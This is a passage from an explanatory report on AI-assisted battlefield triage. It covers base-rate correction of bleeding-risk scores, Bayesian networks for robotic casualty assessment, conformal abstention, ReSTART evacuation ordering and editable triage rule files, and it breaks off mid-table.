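APPRAISE-HRI displays the vital signs and the level, and the FDA summary mentions no setting for the base rate. Adding one would take very little computation. The medic could enter a percentage or, more realistically, pick a description such as "vehicle rollover" or "explosion in a closed space" that the developers had linked to a rate from past incidents. The screen would then show about 7 in 100 beside "level I" rather than about 2 in 100.

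Software that already displays a probability can make the same correction by replacing the old base rate with the new one:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Raising the base rate from 9.2% to 30% multiplies everyone's odds by 4.2, so a casualty shown at 10% moves to 32%. The order of the casualties stays the same, but the correction matters for any rule that uses a cut-off. If the software flags everyone above a 20% risk of bleeding, it flags only level III at the study's base rate. At 30%, it also flags level II, for a total of about four casualties in five. That may reflect the danger accurately, but it doesn't help a medic choose whom to put on one truck, so she may have to move the cut-off as well.

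The base rate has to come from information that the app hasn't already used. A medic who raises it because many casualties have a fast pulse counts the pulse twice, once in the base rate and once in the level. Her knowledge of the weapon and her hands-on examinations are better sources. If she has examined ten casualties and three were bleeding, she might enter 30%, although three out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Using one rate for the whole group also gives the man with the belly wound the same base rate as a man with a broken ankle. Separate rates for torso and limb wounds would be more accurate, but would require another entry for each casualty.

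### Why the ratios may change too

Correcting the base rate assumes that people who are bleeding are spread across the three levels in the same proportions everywhere, and that people who aren't bleeding are too. APPRAISE-HRI's results give some reason to doubt this. In the development data, the ratios for levels I, II and III were 0.28, 1.00 and 5.75. Jaques Reifman, who led the project, told MRDC that the better results in the validation showed the system's robustness. The two studies' intervals overlap for levels I and III, so chance could explain those differences. The intervals for level II don't overlap (0.85–1.15 in development and 0.63–0.76 in validation), although both sets of patients came from American trauma care.

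A battlefield would differ from both in several ways. The validation accepted patients up to the age of 90, whereas soldiers are mostly young and fit and can maintain their blood pressure longer while bleeding. More bleeding soldiers might therefore be rated level I. Soldiers who are not bleeding may have just sprinted under fire, which could cause more of them to be rated level III. After a tourniquet stops the bleeding, the pulse can stay fast because of the blood already lost. Ketamine, a common battlefield painkiller, tends to raise heart rate and blood pressure, and opioids can lower them. A blast to the chest can slow the heart when bleeding alone would speed it up.

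The mix of injuries also differs. Half of the patients Lagazzi and colleagues describe had blast injuries, 37% had penetrating wounds and under 3% had purely blunt injuries. In its validation, APPRAISE-HRI performed consistently across injury types except when confirming bleeding in patients with penetrating wounds. The FDA summary attributes this mainly to the small number of such patients. The evidence is therefore weak for a kind of wound that is common in war.

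If the share of bleeding soldiers rated level I were twice that in the study, with nothing else changed, the ratio for level I would rise to 0.37. In the trench, a "low risk" rating would then mean a risk of nearly 14% rather than 7%. A medic could correct the estimate for level I by entering a higher base rate, but this would make the estimate for level III too high. Getting the right ratios requires outcome data from casualties of this kind.

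AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026) reports that another model had an AUC of about 0.87 when tested on outside groups of patients. But good results in several hospitals don't show that a model's probabilities are accurate, because a model can rank patients well enough for a high AUC while every probability it displays is too low.

Lagazzi and colleagues fitted their model, Field AI Triage, directly to combat records. They trained it on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process with a different fifth each time until every patient had been in a test group. Using combat records removes the dependence on American hospitals, but only 76 of the patients had received blood, and the team lists the small sample and the predominance of military-age men among the study's limitations.

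### Missing and conflicting readings

Field AI Triage fills in a missing value with the median from the other patients. A Bayesian network handles missing values differently. It is a set of linked probability tables, each showing how likely a finding is, given the findings that cause it.

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a network built for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US defence competition in which robots assess casualties from a distance. The team's robots carried a camera, a thermal camera, a microphone, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Separate programs judged particular signs from the sensor data, and the network combined their outputs into nine findings per casualty: severe hemorrhage, respiratory distress, injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs, and eye,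 voice and movement responses.

The probability of any full set of findings is the product of the entries in the tables:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

So the team had to fill in only the small tables, rather than find a figure for every possible combination. It lacked suitable data from mass-casualty incidents, so it interviewed three emergency-medicine experts and converted their answers into probabilities. It gave strong causal links, such as the one from a lost leg to severe hemorrhage, a probability of 0.8 to 0.95, and moderate links 0.4 to 0.6. The experts then checked how the network behaved, and the engineers revised the tables. The network runs in under a thousandth of a second on a cheap, old miniature computer.

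One entry in the network's table gives a casualty with a head wound a 0.7 probability of having closed eyes. The network uses such entries to infer the probability of a cause from an observed sign. For example, suppose one casualty in five has a head wound and 20% of the others also have closed eyes. If a camera program reports closed eyes, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, so the odds of a head wound rise from 0.25 to 0.875 and the probability from 20% to 47%.

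If dust hides the face, the network averages the risk of a head wound for open and closed eyes, weighted by how likely each is. This is called marginalising. There is a 30% chance that the eyes are closed, which would mean a 47% risk, and a 70% chance that they are open, which would mean a 9% risk. The weighted average is 20%, the same as the initial estimate. Filling in the most common value, "open", would have lowered the estimate to 9% even though nobody saw the eyes. Marginalising in this way assumes that the reason the face is hidden is unrelated to the casualty's condition. This is sometimes wrong, since the camera may have missed the face because the man collapsed onto it.

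The network handles false or conflicting reports less well. The separate programs, which other teams had supplied, gave labels without any measure of confidence, so the network treats each label as certain. Consider a program that detects 90% of lost legs but also reports a lost leg in 10% of casualties whose legs are intact. If 5% of casualties have really lost a leg, a report of one is right only about a third of the time. The network would still treat the leg as lost and might put the probability of severe hemorrhage at 90%. If one in five casualties with intact legs is bleeding severely, allowing for the program's errors would give a little over 40%. Evidence from another sensor can lower the estimate of hemorrhage, but it cannot change the network's finding that the leg is missing. Rusiecki and colleagues plan to add confidence figures and to reject doubtful inputs.

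They report field results from two scenarios, an open battlefield and a convoy ambush, with 20 casualties represented by volunteers and mannequins. A hardware failure ruled out a third scenario. Each casualty had nine findings to assess, for a total of 180.

| | Answers given | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | 55 | 25 | 30 |
| Robots with the network | 171 | 96 | 75 |

The network greatly increased the number of right answers and raised the share of answers that were right from 46% to 56%, but it also more than doubled the number of wrong answers. For severe hemorrhage, a yes-or-no question, it was right for 12 of 19 casualties, when tossing a coin would get nine or ten. For head injuries it was right for 15 of 19, although the robots alone had produced no answers. Some of these right answers may come from good inference from other signs, and some from giving the most common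 answer whenever evidence is lacking. The paper doesn't compare the network with a rule that always gives the most common answer, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The network answered all nine questions for 19 of the 20 casualties. Leaving a question blank had no scoring advantage, since a wrong answer earned zero points, the same as no answer. On a battlefield, a wrong "no hemorrhage" can be worse than a blank, because a medic who sees a blank knows to check.

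### When the software should withhold an answer

Software can abstain because a casualty's readings are ambiguous or because the casualty is unlike those in its records. The sepsis model that returned "indeterminate" abstained for the second reason. Checking for unfamiliar cases works only if the records resemble the people being assessed. In the ATRACT study, where cadets acted out injuries, Ahmad and colleagues matched an arm injury to intensive-care records of bleeding, and a collapse to records of cardiac arrest. A soldier wounded in a field differs from both a healthy cadet and an intensive-care patient, so a strict check might lead the software to abstain on nearly every real casualty.

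For ambiguous readings, conformal prediction sets the limits of abstention from past errors. Applied to bleeding, one version works like this:

1. The developers choose an error rate that they will tolerate, for example 10%.
2. They collect 99 bleeding casualties and 99 others whose outcomes they know and whom the model has not trained on, and run the model on all of them.
3. They put the 99 bleeding casualties in order of estimated risk and note the tenth-lowest estimate. Let it be 8%.
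4. They put the 99 others in order and note the tenth-highest estimate. Let it be 35%.
5. For a new casualty, the software rules out "bleeding" if the estimate is below 8%, and rules out "not bleeding" if it is above 35%. Between the two it can rule out neither, so it abstains and asks the medic to examine the casualty.

If a new bleeding casualty comes from the same population as the 99, his estimate is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in their ranking. Ten of those places lie below the tenth-lowest estimate, so the software will wrongly rule out bleeding in 10% of such casualties. This 10% limit holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will abstain more often. The two groups are kept separate because, in a single pool with the base rate of the APPRAISE-HRI study, the software could reach 90% accuracy by declaring that nobody was bleeding.

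A change in the base rate alone does not affect this 10% limit, because the limit concerns only people who are bleeding. If the base rate rises, however, more of the casualties whom the software clears will be bleeding. The limit fails when bleeding people start to produce different readings. If fit soldiers keep a steady pulse for longer, 25 out of 100 bleeding soldiers might score below 8%, and the software would clear all 25 without abstaining. Clinicians would see no sign of this on the screen. The developers would have to collect data on new casualties with known outcomes and set the limits again. Lagazzi and colleagues' data include 76 transfused patients from 37 incidents, which is enough to set a limit, but a unit facing a new weapon has no such patients in the first week.

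Asking for an examination helps only if the medic has time and a better test. Ultrasound can show free blood in the belly, and software can help to read the images. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a review, describes a neural network by Levy and others that detected free fluid with 94% accuracy in 6,650 images. The images came from only 109 trauma cases, so the result is less certain than the number of images suggests. A lone medic with no scanner may accept a higher error rate in exchange for fewer requests. Somebody therefore also has to set the tolerated error rate, and the right setting in a crowded aid station may differ from the one chosen in training.

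### Estimates that go out of date

Lagasse puts the median survival time from hemorrhage at two to three hours, so a risk level from forty minutes ago may be badly out of date. APPRAISE-HRI updates its risk level every minute while the monitor is attached. But a medic with one monitor and a dozen casualties has to keep moving it, and she has only an old risk level for each casualty she has left.

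It is uncertain how quickly the levels go out of date. Lagasse reports that the level stayed the same in more than 70% of comparisons over time, but does not give the time between comparisons. If 30% of levels changed in an hour, at a steady rate, the chance that a level still held after *t* hours would be 0.7 to the power *t*, which falls to 90% after about 18 minutes. A developer could use this method to set an expiry time for each type of wound from its measured rate of change.

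The time stamp on an estimate should show when somebody last measured the casualty. Software may recalculate the estimate every minute from a blood pressure that is half an hour old, so a stamp showing the time of calculation would make it look more current than it is. A new tourniquet, a dose of ketamine, a transfusion or a rough journey on a stretcher should invalidate an estimate immediately, whatever its age. Someone has to enter these events if the software can't detect them.

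When an estimate expires, the screen could replace the level with a request to reassess. An old reading is weaker evidence than a new one, so the estimated risk for an expired level I should rise gradually towards the base rate, from 7% towards 30% in the trench. Lowering the risk for an expired level III in the same way would be dangerous, because an untreated casualty who was bleeding has probably got worse. He should keep his place until someone examines him.

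Short expiry times create a lot of work. With the 40 wounded Marines in Donham's example and a limit of 15 minutes, a single medic would have to make 160 checks an hour, which would take 80 minutes at half a minute each. The limits therefore have to vary with the injury, so that a man with a torso wound is checked often and a man with a cut hand only rarely. Lightly wounded soldiers can also take some of the pulses.

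A new level should replace the old one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from successive readings would be a mistake, because the readings come from the same patient, and whatever hid the bleeding in the first minute probably still hides it in the third. With multiplication, three readings at level I in three minutes would lower the estimated risk in the trench from 30% to 0.25%. The validation's likelihood ratios come from a single level per patient, so they don't justify multiplying across repeated readings.

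The change between readings is also informative. A pulse that has risen from 80 to 108 in half an hour suggests continuing blood loss, while one that has fallen from 130 to 108 may belong to a frightened man who is calming down. A model given only one set of readings per casualty cannot use this information, a limitation Lagazzi and colleagues acknowledge in their own data.

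## Turning risk into priority when resources change

To fill the next place on a vehicle, a medic has to compare how each casualty would fare if he left now with how he would fare if he left later. A risk estimate alone doesn't show this difference. A man who will almost certainly die wherever he is has the highest risk in the group but gains almost nothing from the place. A man with a cut hand gains nothing either, because he will survive anyway. The casualties who gain most are between these extremes, and who they are depends on how long those left behind will have to wait.

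Vehicles also differ in how long each trip ties them up, so the comparison has to include the cost of the trip:

priority = (survival if he leaves now − survival if he leaves later) ÷ vehicle time used

Suppose one casualty gains 0.40 from leaving now but needs a two-hour trip, while two others gain 0.30 each from one-hour trips. The first gains 0.20 per vehicle-hour and the others each gain 0.30, so the two short trips do more good. *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents* (Mills, 2012), an operations research dissertation, applies the same reasoning to ambulances shared between two incidents. An ambulance working a mile from the hospital moves far more patients in an hour than one working twenty miles away. If the scarce resource is an operating table or a stock of blood, the divisor becomes table-hours or units of blood.

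How long a casualty waits depends on who leaves before them, so "later" has no fixed length. For a small group, the safest method is to compare complete departure sequences.

### One vehicle, then two

In this invented example, two immediate and two delayed casualties are waiting, and one vehicle takes one casualty an hour. The table gives each casualty's chance of survival by hour of departure. The last row is the difference between the two categories.

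| Hour of departure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Delayed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Adding up the four chances gives the expected number of survivors, meaning the average over many such incidents.

| Order of departure | Chances added | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, immediate, delayed, delayed | 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.70 + 0.30 | 1.85 |
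| Delayed, delayed, immediate, immediate | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Immediate, delayed, delayed, immediate | 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.05 | 2.25 |

The last order is the best possible. At the start, waiting an hour raises an immediate casualty's risk of death by 35 percentage points and a delayed casualty's by only 5, so an immediate casualty should take the first trip. An hour later, waiting another hour raises the remaining immediate casualty's risk by 15 points and a delayed casualty's by 20. A delayed casualty should therefore go next, even though the immediate casualty is still in far more danger, with a 75% risk of death if he leaves at that moment, compared with 10% for a delayed casualty.

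The result also follows from the gap row. If immediate casualties could fill all four places, the expected number of survivors would be 1.00. Each place given to a delayed casualty adds the gap for that hour, so the delayed casualties should have hours 1 and 2, where the gaps are widest. This gives 1.00 + 0.65 + 0.60 = 2.25 expected survivors.

Adding a second vehicle changes which order is best, because two casualties can now leave at hour 0 and two at hour 1. Sending the immediate casualties first gives 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 3.0 expected survivors, and sending the delayed ones first gives 2.4. The delayed casualties' chance of survival barely falls in one hour, so START's fixed order is right here.

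Comparing casualties over only the next hour can be misleading. In an example with one vehicle, one immediate casualty and three delayed ones, waiting the first hour still lowers the immediate casualty's chance of survival more than it lowers a delayed casualty's. Even so, sending him last gives 2.60 expected survivors, while sending him first gives 2.50. Going first instead of last raises his own chance by 0.55, but each delayed casualty then leaves an hour later, which reduces the expected number of survivors among those three by 0.65.

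Mills proves a general rule behind these cases. If one category's survival falls at least as fast as another's throughout the operation, that category should always go first, regardless of which has the higher survival. A faster fall during only part of the operation is not enough, as the case with three delayed casualties illustrates. Large incidents last longer, so they are less likely to meet this condition, and a fixed order is less likely to be best.

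Some newer software still ranks casualties by danger alone. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* describes a model that forecasts how long each casualty would survive without treatment and ranks those with the shortest time first. This is sensible when there are plenty of vehicles. In the one-vehicle example, the model would presumably send both immediate casualties first, giving 1.85 expected survivors.

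The assumed shape of the curve also matters. *Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (2025) describes a training simulator in which a patient's score falls in a straight line with the time taken to reach Role 2. The simulator uses the NATO evacuation standards of one hour for urgent patients and four hours for priority patients. With straight lines, the score in the steeper category keeps falling faster until it reaches zero, so a switch like the one above cannot be worthwhile before then.

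### How ReSTART decides the order

Mills, Argon and colleagues (2014), in *ReSTART*, turned this reasoning into a rule that a responder can work out with a few numbers. ReSTART stands for Resource-based START. It keeps START's categories and changes only the order in which immediate and delayed patients leave. Minor and expectant patients still come after both. The responder needs five inputs:

- *V*, the number of patients the fleet can carry at once. An ambulance with room for two counts as two.
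- *R*, the round-trip time to the hospital.
- *I*, the number of immediate patients.
- *D*, the number of delayed patients.
- *T*, the time after the incident when delayed patients' survival starts to fall faster than immediate patients' survival.

The scarcity parameter is

*S* = *T* − *DR* ÷ 2*V*

The fleet needs *DR* ÷ *V* minutes to move all the delayed patients. Subtracting half of that from *T* starts their transport early enough for about half to leave before *T* and half after it. In the ambulance example, this corresponds to giving the delayed casualties the hours with the widest gaps. A lower *S* means that transport is scarcer. The rule then has three branches:

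1. If *S* is zero or less, move all the delayed patients first.
2. If *S* is at least *IR* ÷ *V*, the time needed to move all the immediate patients, move the immediate patients first. This is ordinary START.
3. If *S* lies between those values, move immediate patients for *S* minutes, then all the delayed patients, then any immediate patients who remain.

Mills and colleagues work through an example in which a theatre shooting leaves 30 immediate and 30 delayed patients. Twelve ambulances make 30-minute round trips, and *T* is 67 minutes, so *S* = 67 − (30 × 30) ÷ 24 = 29.5. Moving all the immediate patients would take 75 minutes, so the third branch applies. About 12 immediate patients leave in the first half-hour. The delayed patients leave over the next 75 minutes, followed by the other 18 immediate patients.

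A simplified version, Simple-ReSTART, avoids the switch. Responders move the delayed patients first if *I* + *D* is greater than 2*VT* ÷ *R*, and otherwise move the immediate patients first. The two versions respond to the number of ambulances like this:

| Ambulances | *S* (minutes) | ReSTART | Simple-ReSTART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8 | Delayed first | Delayed first |
| 9 | 17 | Switch after 17 minutes | Delayed first |
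| 12 | 29.5 | Switch after 29.5 minutes | Delayed first |
| 15 | 37 | Switch after 37 minutes | Immediate first |
| 21 | 45.6 | Immediate first | Immediate first |

Simple-ReSTART uses only the total number of immediate and delayed patients, so mistaking one category for the other doesn't affect the choice. Its weakness is that between 12 and 15 ambulances, a small change in fleet size reverses the whole priority order.

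Mills and colleagues acknowledge that under the first branch, immediate patients in effect become expectant. A medic would leave behind people she could have saved one at a time so that she could save a larger number of others. Leaving patients who are still talking to her is hard, and it is justified only if the inputs are roughly right.

### The simulated gain

Mills and colleagues generated 3,000 random incidents with 25 to 125 patients, 2 to 15 ambulances and average one-way trips of 10 to 45 minutes. They ran each incident with a mild, a mixed and a severe set of injuries, for 9,000 simulations in all. They measured critical mortality, the percentage of immediate and delayed patients who die.

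ReSTART lowered critical mortality by an average of 8.5% to 9.3% compared with START, depending on the severity of the injuries. The reduction varied far more with the number of ambulances. With randomly distributed severities, it averaged 16.0% with three ambulances and 2.9% with fourteen. The paper doesn't state whether these figures are percentage points or shares of START's mortality, so converting them into lives saved would be unreliable.

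In the worst of the 9,000 simulations, mortality was 2.2% higher with ReSTART, although an earlier paper on the underlying mathematics, *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents*, reports that its policy outperformed START in every scenario considered. Simple-ReSTART achieved nearly the same average gain (8.1%, compared with 8.6% for ReSTART), but in its worst simulation mortality was 6.3% higher. Such increases mostly occurred in incidents close to the threshold at which Simple-ReSTART's recommendation reverses.

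Mills's dissertation simulates incidents with 50 patients and half-hour round trips, comparing a close variant of ReSTART with START and with a policy of always moving delayed patients first. With five ambulances, the variant's average gain over START ranged from 0.7% to 6.8% across five severity scenarios, but its gain over delayed-first was never more than 1.5%. When vehicles are very scarce, most of the benefit therefore comes from no longer putting every immediate patient first, and choosing the exact minute to switch adds little. Delayed-first would still be a poor default. With fifteen ambulances in the two mildest scenarios, START did about as well as the variant, while delayed-first did 2.3% to 2.8% worse.

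All of these results depend on survival curves that nobody has measured at a real mass-casualty incident. The developers of the Sacco Triage Method asked a panel of experts to estimate how survival changes with time, and Mills converted those estimates to START's categories with the help of one emergency physician. The main simulations use the same curves to set the rule and to decide who survives, so they show only that the rule works if the curves are right. Mills and colleagues call for further validation before anyone uses the rule in the field.

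### When an input is wrong

ReSTART's basic model assumes that responders have already found and sorted every patient, that all patients go to one hospital or to hospitals equally far away, and that a patient's chances of survival depend only on triage category and time of departure. It treats transport as the only bottleneck. If the hospital's only operating table is busy for five hours, sending patients in the delayed category there first may only move their wait from the scene to the hospital.

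In the ambulance example, planning for the wrong number of vehicles lowers the expected number of survivors. Suppose the medic plans for two vehicles and sends the immediate casualties first, but only one vehicle ever comes. Keeping to that order yields 1.85 expected survivors when 2.25 was possible. Now suppose she plans for one vehicle and a second turns up at the start. If she keeps to her planned order, one immediate and one delayed casualty leave in each hour, which yields 2.70 expected survivors instead of 3.0. In either case, she can see how many vehicles have arrived and work out the order again.

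An error in the survival curves is harder to notice. Suppose the medic has blood to give, and the delayed casualties hold up better than the records suggest, with survival chances of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.85. With one vehicle, evacuating the immediate casualties first now yields 2.60 expected survivors, compared with 2.48 for the order that was best before. Good care at the collection point has changed which order is best, but software that relies on the old curve would still recommend the previous one.

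Mills tested the effect of inaccurate curves by randomly changing each curve's starting height, time scale and steepness by up to 10%, while the policy kept using the original curves. The full ReSTART variant then did significantly worse than START in 2 of 7,500 simulated incidents, and the simplified variant in 203. With changes of up to 20%, the counts rose to 82 and 281. The full variant is less sensitive to these errors because a small error in *T* shifts the switch by a few minutes, whereas in the simplified variant it can reverse the order for the whole incident.

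Those tests offer limited reassurance, because *T* may be wrong by much more than 20%. In Mills's five severity scenarios, *T* is 8, 18, 35, 51 and 71 minutes. If the true value at the theatre were 35 minutes instead of 67, *S* would fall from 29.5 to −2.5, and the delayed patients should all have gone first.

Long waits have the same effect on the rule. The medic in an earlier section learned that trucks would arrive in four hours, which is longer than any of the five values of *T*, so ReSTART would put every delayed casualty first. That conclusion needs care because the curves cover penetrating injuries and prompt hospital treatment. They also describe everyone who started in a category, including those who have died by the time the truck comes. In the ambulance example, an immediate casualty who leaves at hour 1 has a 0.25 chance of survival. If 40% of such casualties die during the first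 hour, one who is still alive has a chance of 0.25 ÷ 0.60, or about 42%. The delayed casualties should still go next in that example, but the correction could change the order if the figures were closer. Casualties still alive after a long wait therefore need a fresh assessment.

Sorting errors and late discoveries do less damage than might be expected, provided that someone keeps recalculating. In an adaptive version, Mills subtracts the time that has already passed and counts only the delayed patients still waiting:

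*S* at time *t* = *T* − *t* − (delayed patients still waiting × *R*) ÷ 2*V*

In the middle severity scenario with five ambulances, the average gain over START was 6.2% when every patient was correctly sorted. It fell to 5.6% when triage mislabelled 40% of delayed patients as immediate and 5% of immediate patients as delayed, with a second triage correcting the labels after 40 minutes. The gain was still 4.9% when responders could reach only a fifth of the patients at first and the rest at 30 and 60 minutes.

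The sorting errors also affect the survival curves. If the delayed group contains as many unrecognised emergencies as it did in the trauma-centre study described earlier, its average survival will start to fall sooner than a textbook definition of "delayed" implies. Mills argues that researchers should estimate the curves from the people whom responders place in each category, including those placed there by mistake.

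### Policies that recalculate as casualties deteriorate

ReSTART divides seriously hurt people into two groups and treats everyone in a group alike. The earlier Sacco Triage Method gives each patient one of 13 scores. It then finds the order that saves the most people by using linear programming, a standard technique for allocating limited resources. In an example that Mills cites, the recommended order by score was 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, with 4 and 3 each appearing twice. A responder can hardly check such a list by intuition. Mills also cites a review of the response to a bridge collapse, which concluded that the method would not have helped because the casualties would have left the scene before anyone entered their data.

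Later researchers have tried to make decisions one at a time as the situation changes. Many use a Markov decision process, a model in which each decision depends on the current state: who is waiting, how they are doing, where the vehicles are and which hospitals have room. The value of a state is the number of survivors to be expected from it if every later decision is the best one:

value of a state = highest, over the possible decisions, of (survivors from this trip + average value of the states that may follow)

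This method solves the ambulance example by working backwards. At hour 2, with one casualty of each category left, sending the delayed one gives 0.70 and leaves 0.05 for the last trip, a total of 0.75. Sending the immediate one gives 0.10 and leaves 0.30, a total of 0.40. The state is worth the higher total, 0.75. At hour 1, with one immediate and two delayed casualties left, sending a delayed one is worth 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65, and sending the immediate one is worth 0.25 + 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.25. At hour 0, sending an immediate casualty adds 0.60 to the 1.65, which gives the 2.25 found earlier. If a vehicle breaks down, the software solves the problem again from the new state.

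*Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys recent work of this kind. Shin and Lee's model, for instance, uses current information from hospitals to choose both the next patient and the destination, whereas ReSTART assumes a single hospital. Military models must also allow for future casualties. *Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms* (2024) covers planning for evacuations that combine aircraft and boats, and cites an earlier model by Keneally, Robbins and Lunday that dispatches helicopters over a long period of combat. Over such a period, holding a helicopter back for a worse case may save more people than sending it at once.

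The number of states grows very quickly. Twenty casualties who can each be in one of five conditions make about 95 trillion combinations, before counting the vehicles. Researchers therefore turn to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from many simulated incidents which decisions lead to good results. Pu and colleagues report that Jenkins and others trained two such policies for military evacuation, one of them with a neural network, and that both beat the traditional dispatch policy used as a benchmark. Pu and colleagues also note that learned policies need plenty of training data and are hard to interpret. A medic who disagrees with ReSTART can look at *T* or the ambulance count and find the figure she thinks is wrong, but she can't do this with a neural network's internal valuation. She can still correct the network's inputs, but if the corrected situation is unlike those in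 the training simulations, she has no assurance that the new answer is any good.

A policy can also recalculate constantly and still optimize the wrong quantity. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained for drones that carry medical supplies. Each simulated patient has their own survival curve, and the patient's priority weight rises as survival falls past set thresholds. The drones' software receives the weights and the time remaining, but not the curves. With five drones and up to fifty patients, the policy delivered to more than 95% of patients, and mortality was low in every triage category.

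The rising weights protect stable patients from neglect, since someone who waits long enough becomes urgent. But they also raise a patient's priority when the chance of saving them may be disappearing, whereas ReSTART can lower it in that situation. This difference hardly matters if nearly everyone gets a delivery, as in these simulations, but it could matter a great deal with one drone for fifty patients. The reported results don't show how well the policy would perform in that case.

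GuardianTwin, a planning system for battlefield evacuation, recalculates openly, from stated rules. Chapman, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming*, describe a scenario with five vehicles and eleven casualties, of whom three are immediate, five urgent and three minor. Going by category alone, the three immediate casualties and two of the urgent ones would get the vehicles, no matter how far away they were or whether the airspace was open. GuardianTwin instead chooses the set of trips with the highest total of

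1 + severity score − trip time

for everyone evacuated. The severity score runs from 0 to 1. The system calculates it from the injuries, the vital signs or both, depending on what the medic has been able to record. Planners can also require that a vehicle reach each casualty it is assigned to before he needs a lifesaving treatment. Such a deadline acts as a crude survival curve, with a full chance before the cut-off and none after it. The severity score itself says nothing about whether a severely hurt casualty will benefit from the trip.

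Chapman and colleagues report an average of 35.75% fewer casualties than with standard baselines. They used synthetic data because real records are too sensitive to obtain, and some of the researchers work for SimWerx, the company behind GuardianTwin. The result suggests that accounting for distance and deadlines helps in exercises designed around those problems.

### What a medic can correct in the field

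People at the scene can see most of ReSTART's inputs or hear about them by radio. Mills and colleagues built a web tool with sliders for survival, travel time and the number of ambulances, and the recommendation changes as the user moves them. The theatre example shows how much each correction can matter. Each row below differs from the original plan by one fact.

| What the medic learns | *S* (minutes) | Recommendation |
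|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 29.5 | Switch after 29.5 minutes |
| Only six ambulances are coming | −8 | Delayed first |
| A round trip takes an hour | −8 | Delayed first |
| Ten of the delayed patients are really immediate | 42 | Switch after 42 minutes |
| Loading starts 20 minutes late | 9.5 | Switch after 9.5 minutes |
| *T* is probably 35 minutes | −2.5 | Delayed first |

Doubling the trip time has the same effect as losing half the fleet, so a blocked road or a longer route around enemy drones should be entered as promptly as a destroyed vehicle. These corrections are also the easiest to make, because the medic enters a number she can observe and doesn't have to judge a prognosis. Someone at the unit's headquarters could enter them for her.

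The category counts take more of her time because she has to examine people again. *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions* analyses a lone provider in a war zone and points out that assessing one patient delays treatment for that patient and for everyone else. START takes about 30 seconds per person, so sorting 40 casualties takes 20 minutes, and in that time some of the immediate casualties lose much of the benefit of leaving early. A lone medic may do better by loading an obviously urgent casualty at once and finishing the count while the vehicle is away. In the ambulance example, the best first passenger was an immediate casualty whether one vehicle or two came, so she could have sent him before she knew how many were coming.

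*T* is the input she is least able to check. She can't observe a survival curve, and one casualty who collapses early is weak evidence about the rest. Mills and colleagues prefer that planners set *T* before an incident, but concede that a responder's clinical impression of the injuries may be the only realistic way to estimate it. Software could let her choose between a few prepared curves, for example for blast wounds, gunshot wounds and patients who have received blood, and show whether the choice changes the recommended order. If every plausible curve gives the same order, she needn't choose. If the orders differ, the software should display them, because the choice then depends on her judgement of the wounds.

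## Changing the rules and goals the system applies

Correcting the ambulance count or *T* changes the numbers a rule uses, but not the rule. The rule itself may also need to change, for example when a unit starts handing its casualties to a civilian hospital that sorts people differently, or when a commander changes the goal of the sorting. If programmers wrote the categories and the goal into the same code as the risk model, a medic has to wait for a new version of the software. Developers can avoid this by storing the rules separately from the model.

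### Rules in a file of their own

Alnuaimi (2025), in *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform*, describes a design of this kind from a military hospital in Abu Dhabi. It works in four steps:

1. Wearable sensors send heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (how much of its possible oxygen load the blood is carrying) to a model, which turns them into a severity score from 0 to 1.
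2. The software opens a file for the chosen triage scheme. The file lists thresholds, categories and colours, and the software uses it to convert the score and the readings into a category.
3. Hard rules then apply whatever the score. In Alnuaimi's example, anyone whose oxygen saturation is below 85% becomes immediate.
4. The medic sees a coloured badge, and the software attaches a short reason to each decision, such as low oxygen.

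(Alnuaimi calls the hard rules "overrides", but they run automatically, without a clinician.)

The files are plain text that a person can read and edit. A medic can switch schemes with one tap or load an edited threshold, without changing the model. The software can also apply several schemes to the same readings and show the results side by side, which would help when a military team hands a casualty over to a civilian one.

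Some schemes need more than a file, though. START depends on whether the casualty can obey a simple command, which a heart-rate sensor can't measure. Alnuaimi also lists MARCH, an order for checking and treating a casualty: massive hemorrhage first, then airway, respiration, circulation, and hypothermia or head injury. MARCH doesn't sort casualties into colours, so someone would have to invent thresholds for doing so.

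The paper reports no trial of its design, so its figures of 30% faster triage and 85% agreement with experts are forecasts. Alnuaimi plans to run the schemes on hospital records and synthetic data, then compare manual with software-assisted triage in randomized military drills. The drills would also measure how long a medic takes to switch schemes, which is sensible because switching under stress could add to the workload that the software is meant to reduce. The model would run on remote servers, at least at first, so a unit could not rely on it while the enemy was jamming its signal.

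### One edited threshold

Suppose a unit's file classes a casualty as immediate if the severity score is 0.60 or more, or if oxygen saturation is below 85%. Scores from 0.30 to 0.59 mean delayed, and lower scores mean minimal. The unit then moves to a mountain post at 4,000 metres, where even healthy newcomers can have saturations in the low 80s. The medic lowers the saturation threshold from 85% to 75% and changes nothing else.

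| Casualty | Severity score | Oxygen saturation | Category at 85% | Category at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
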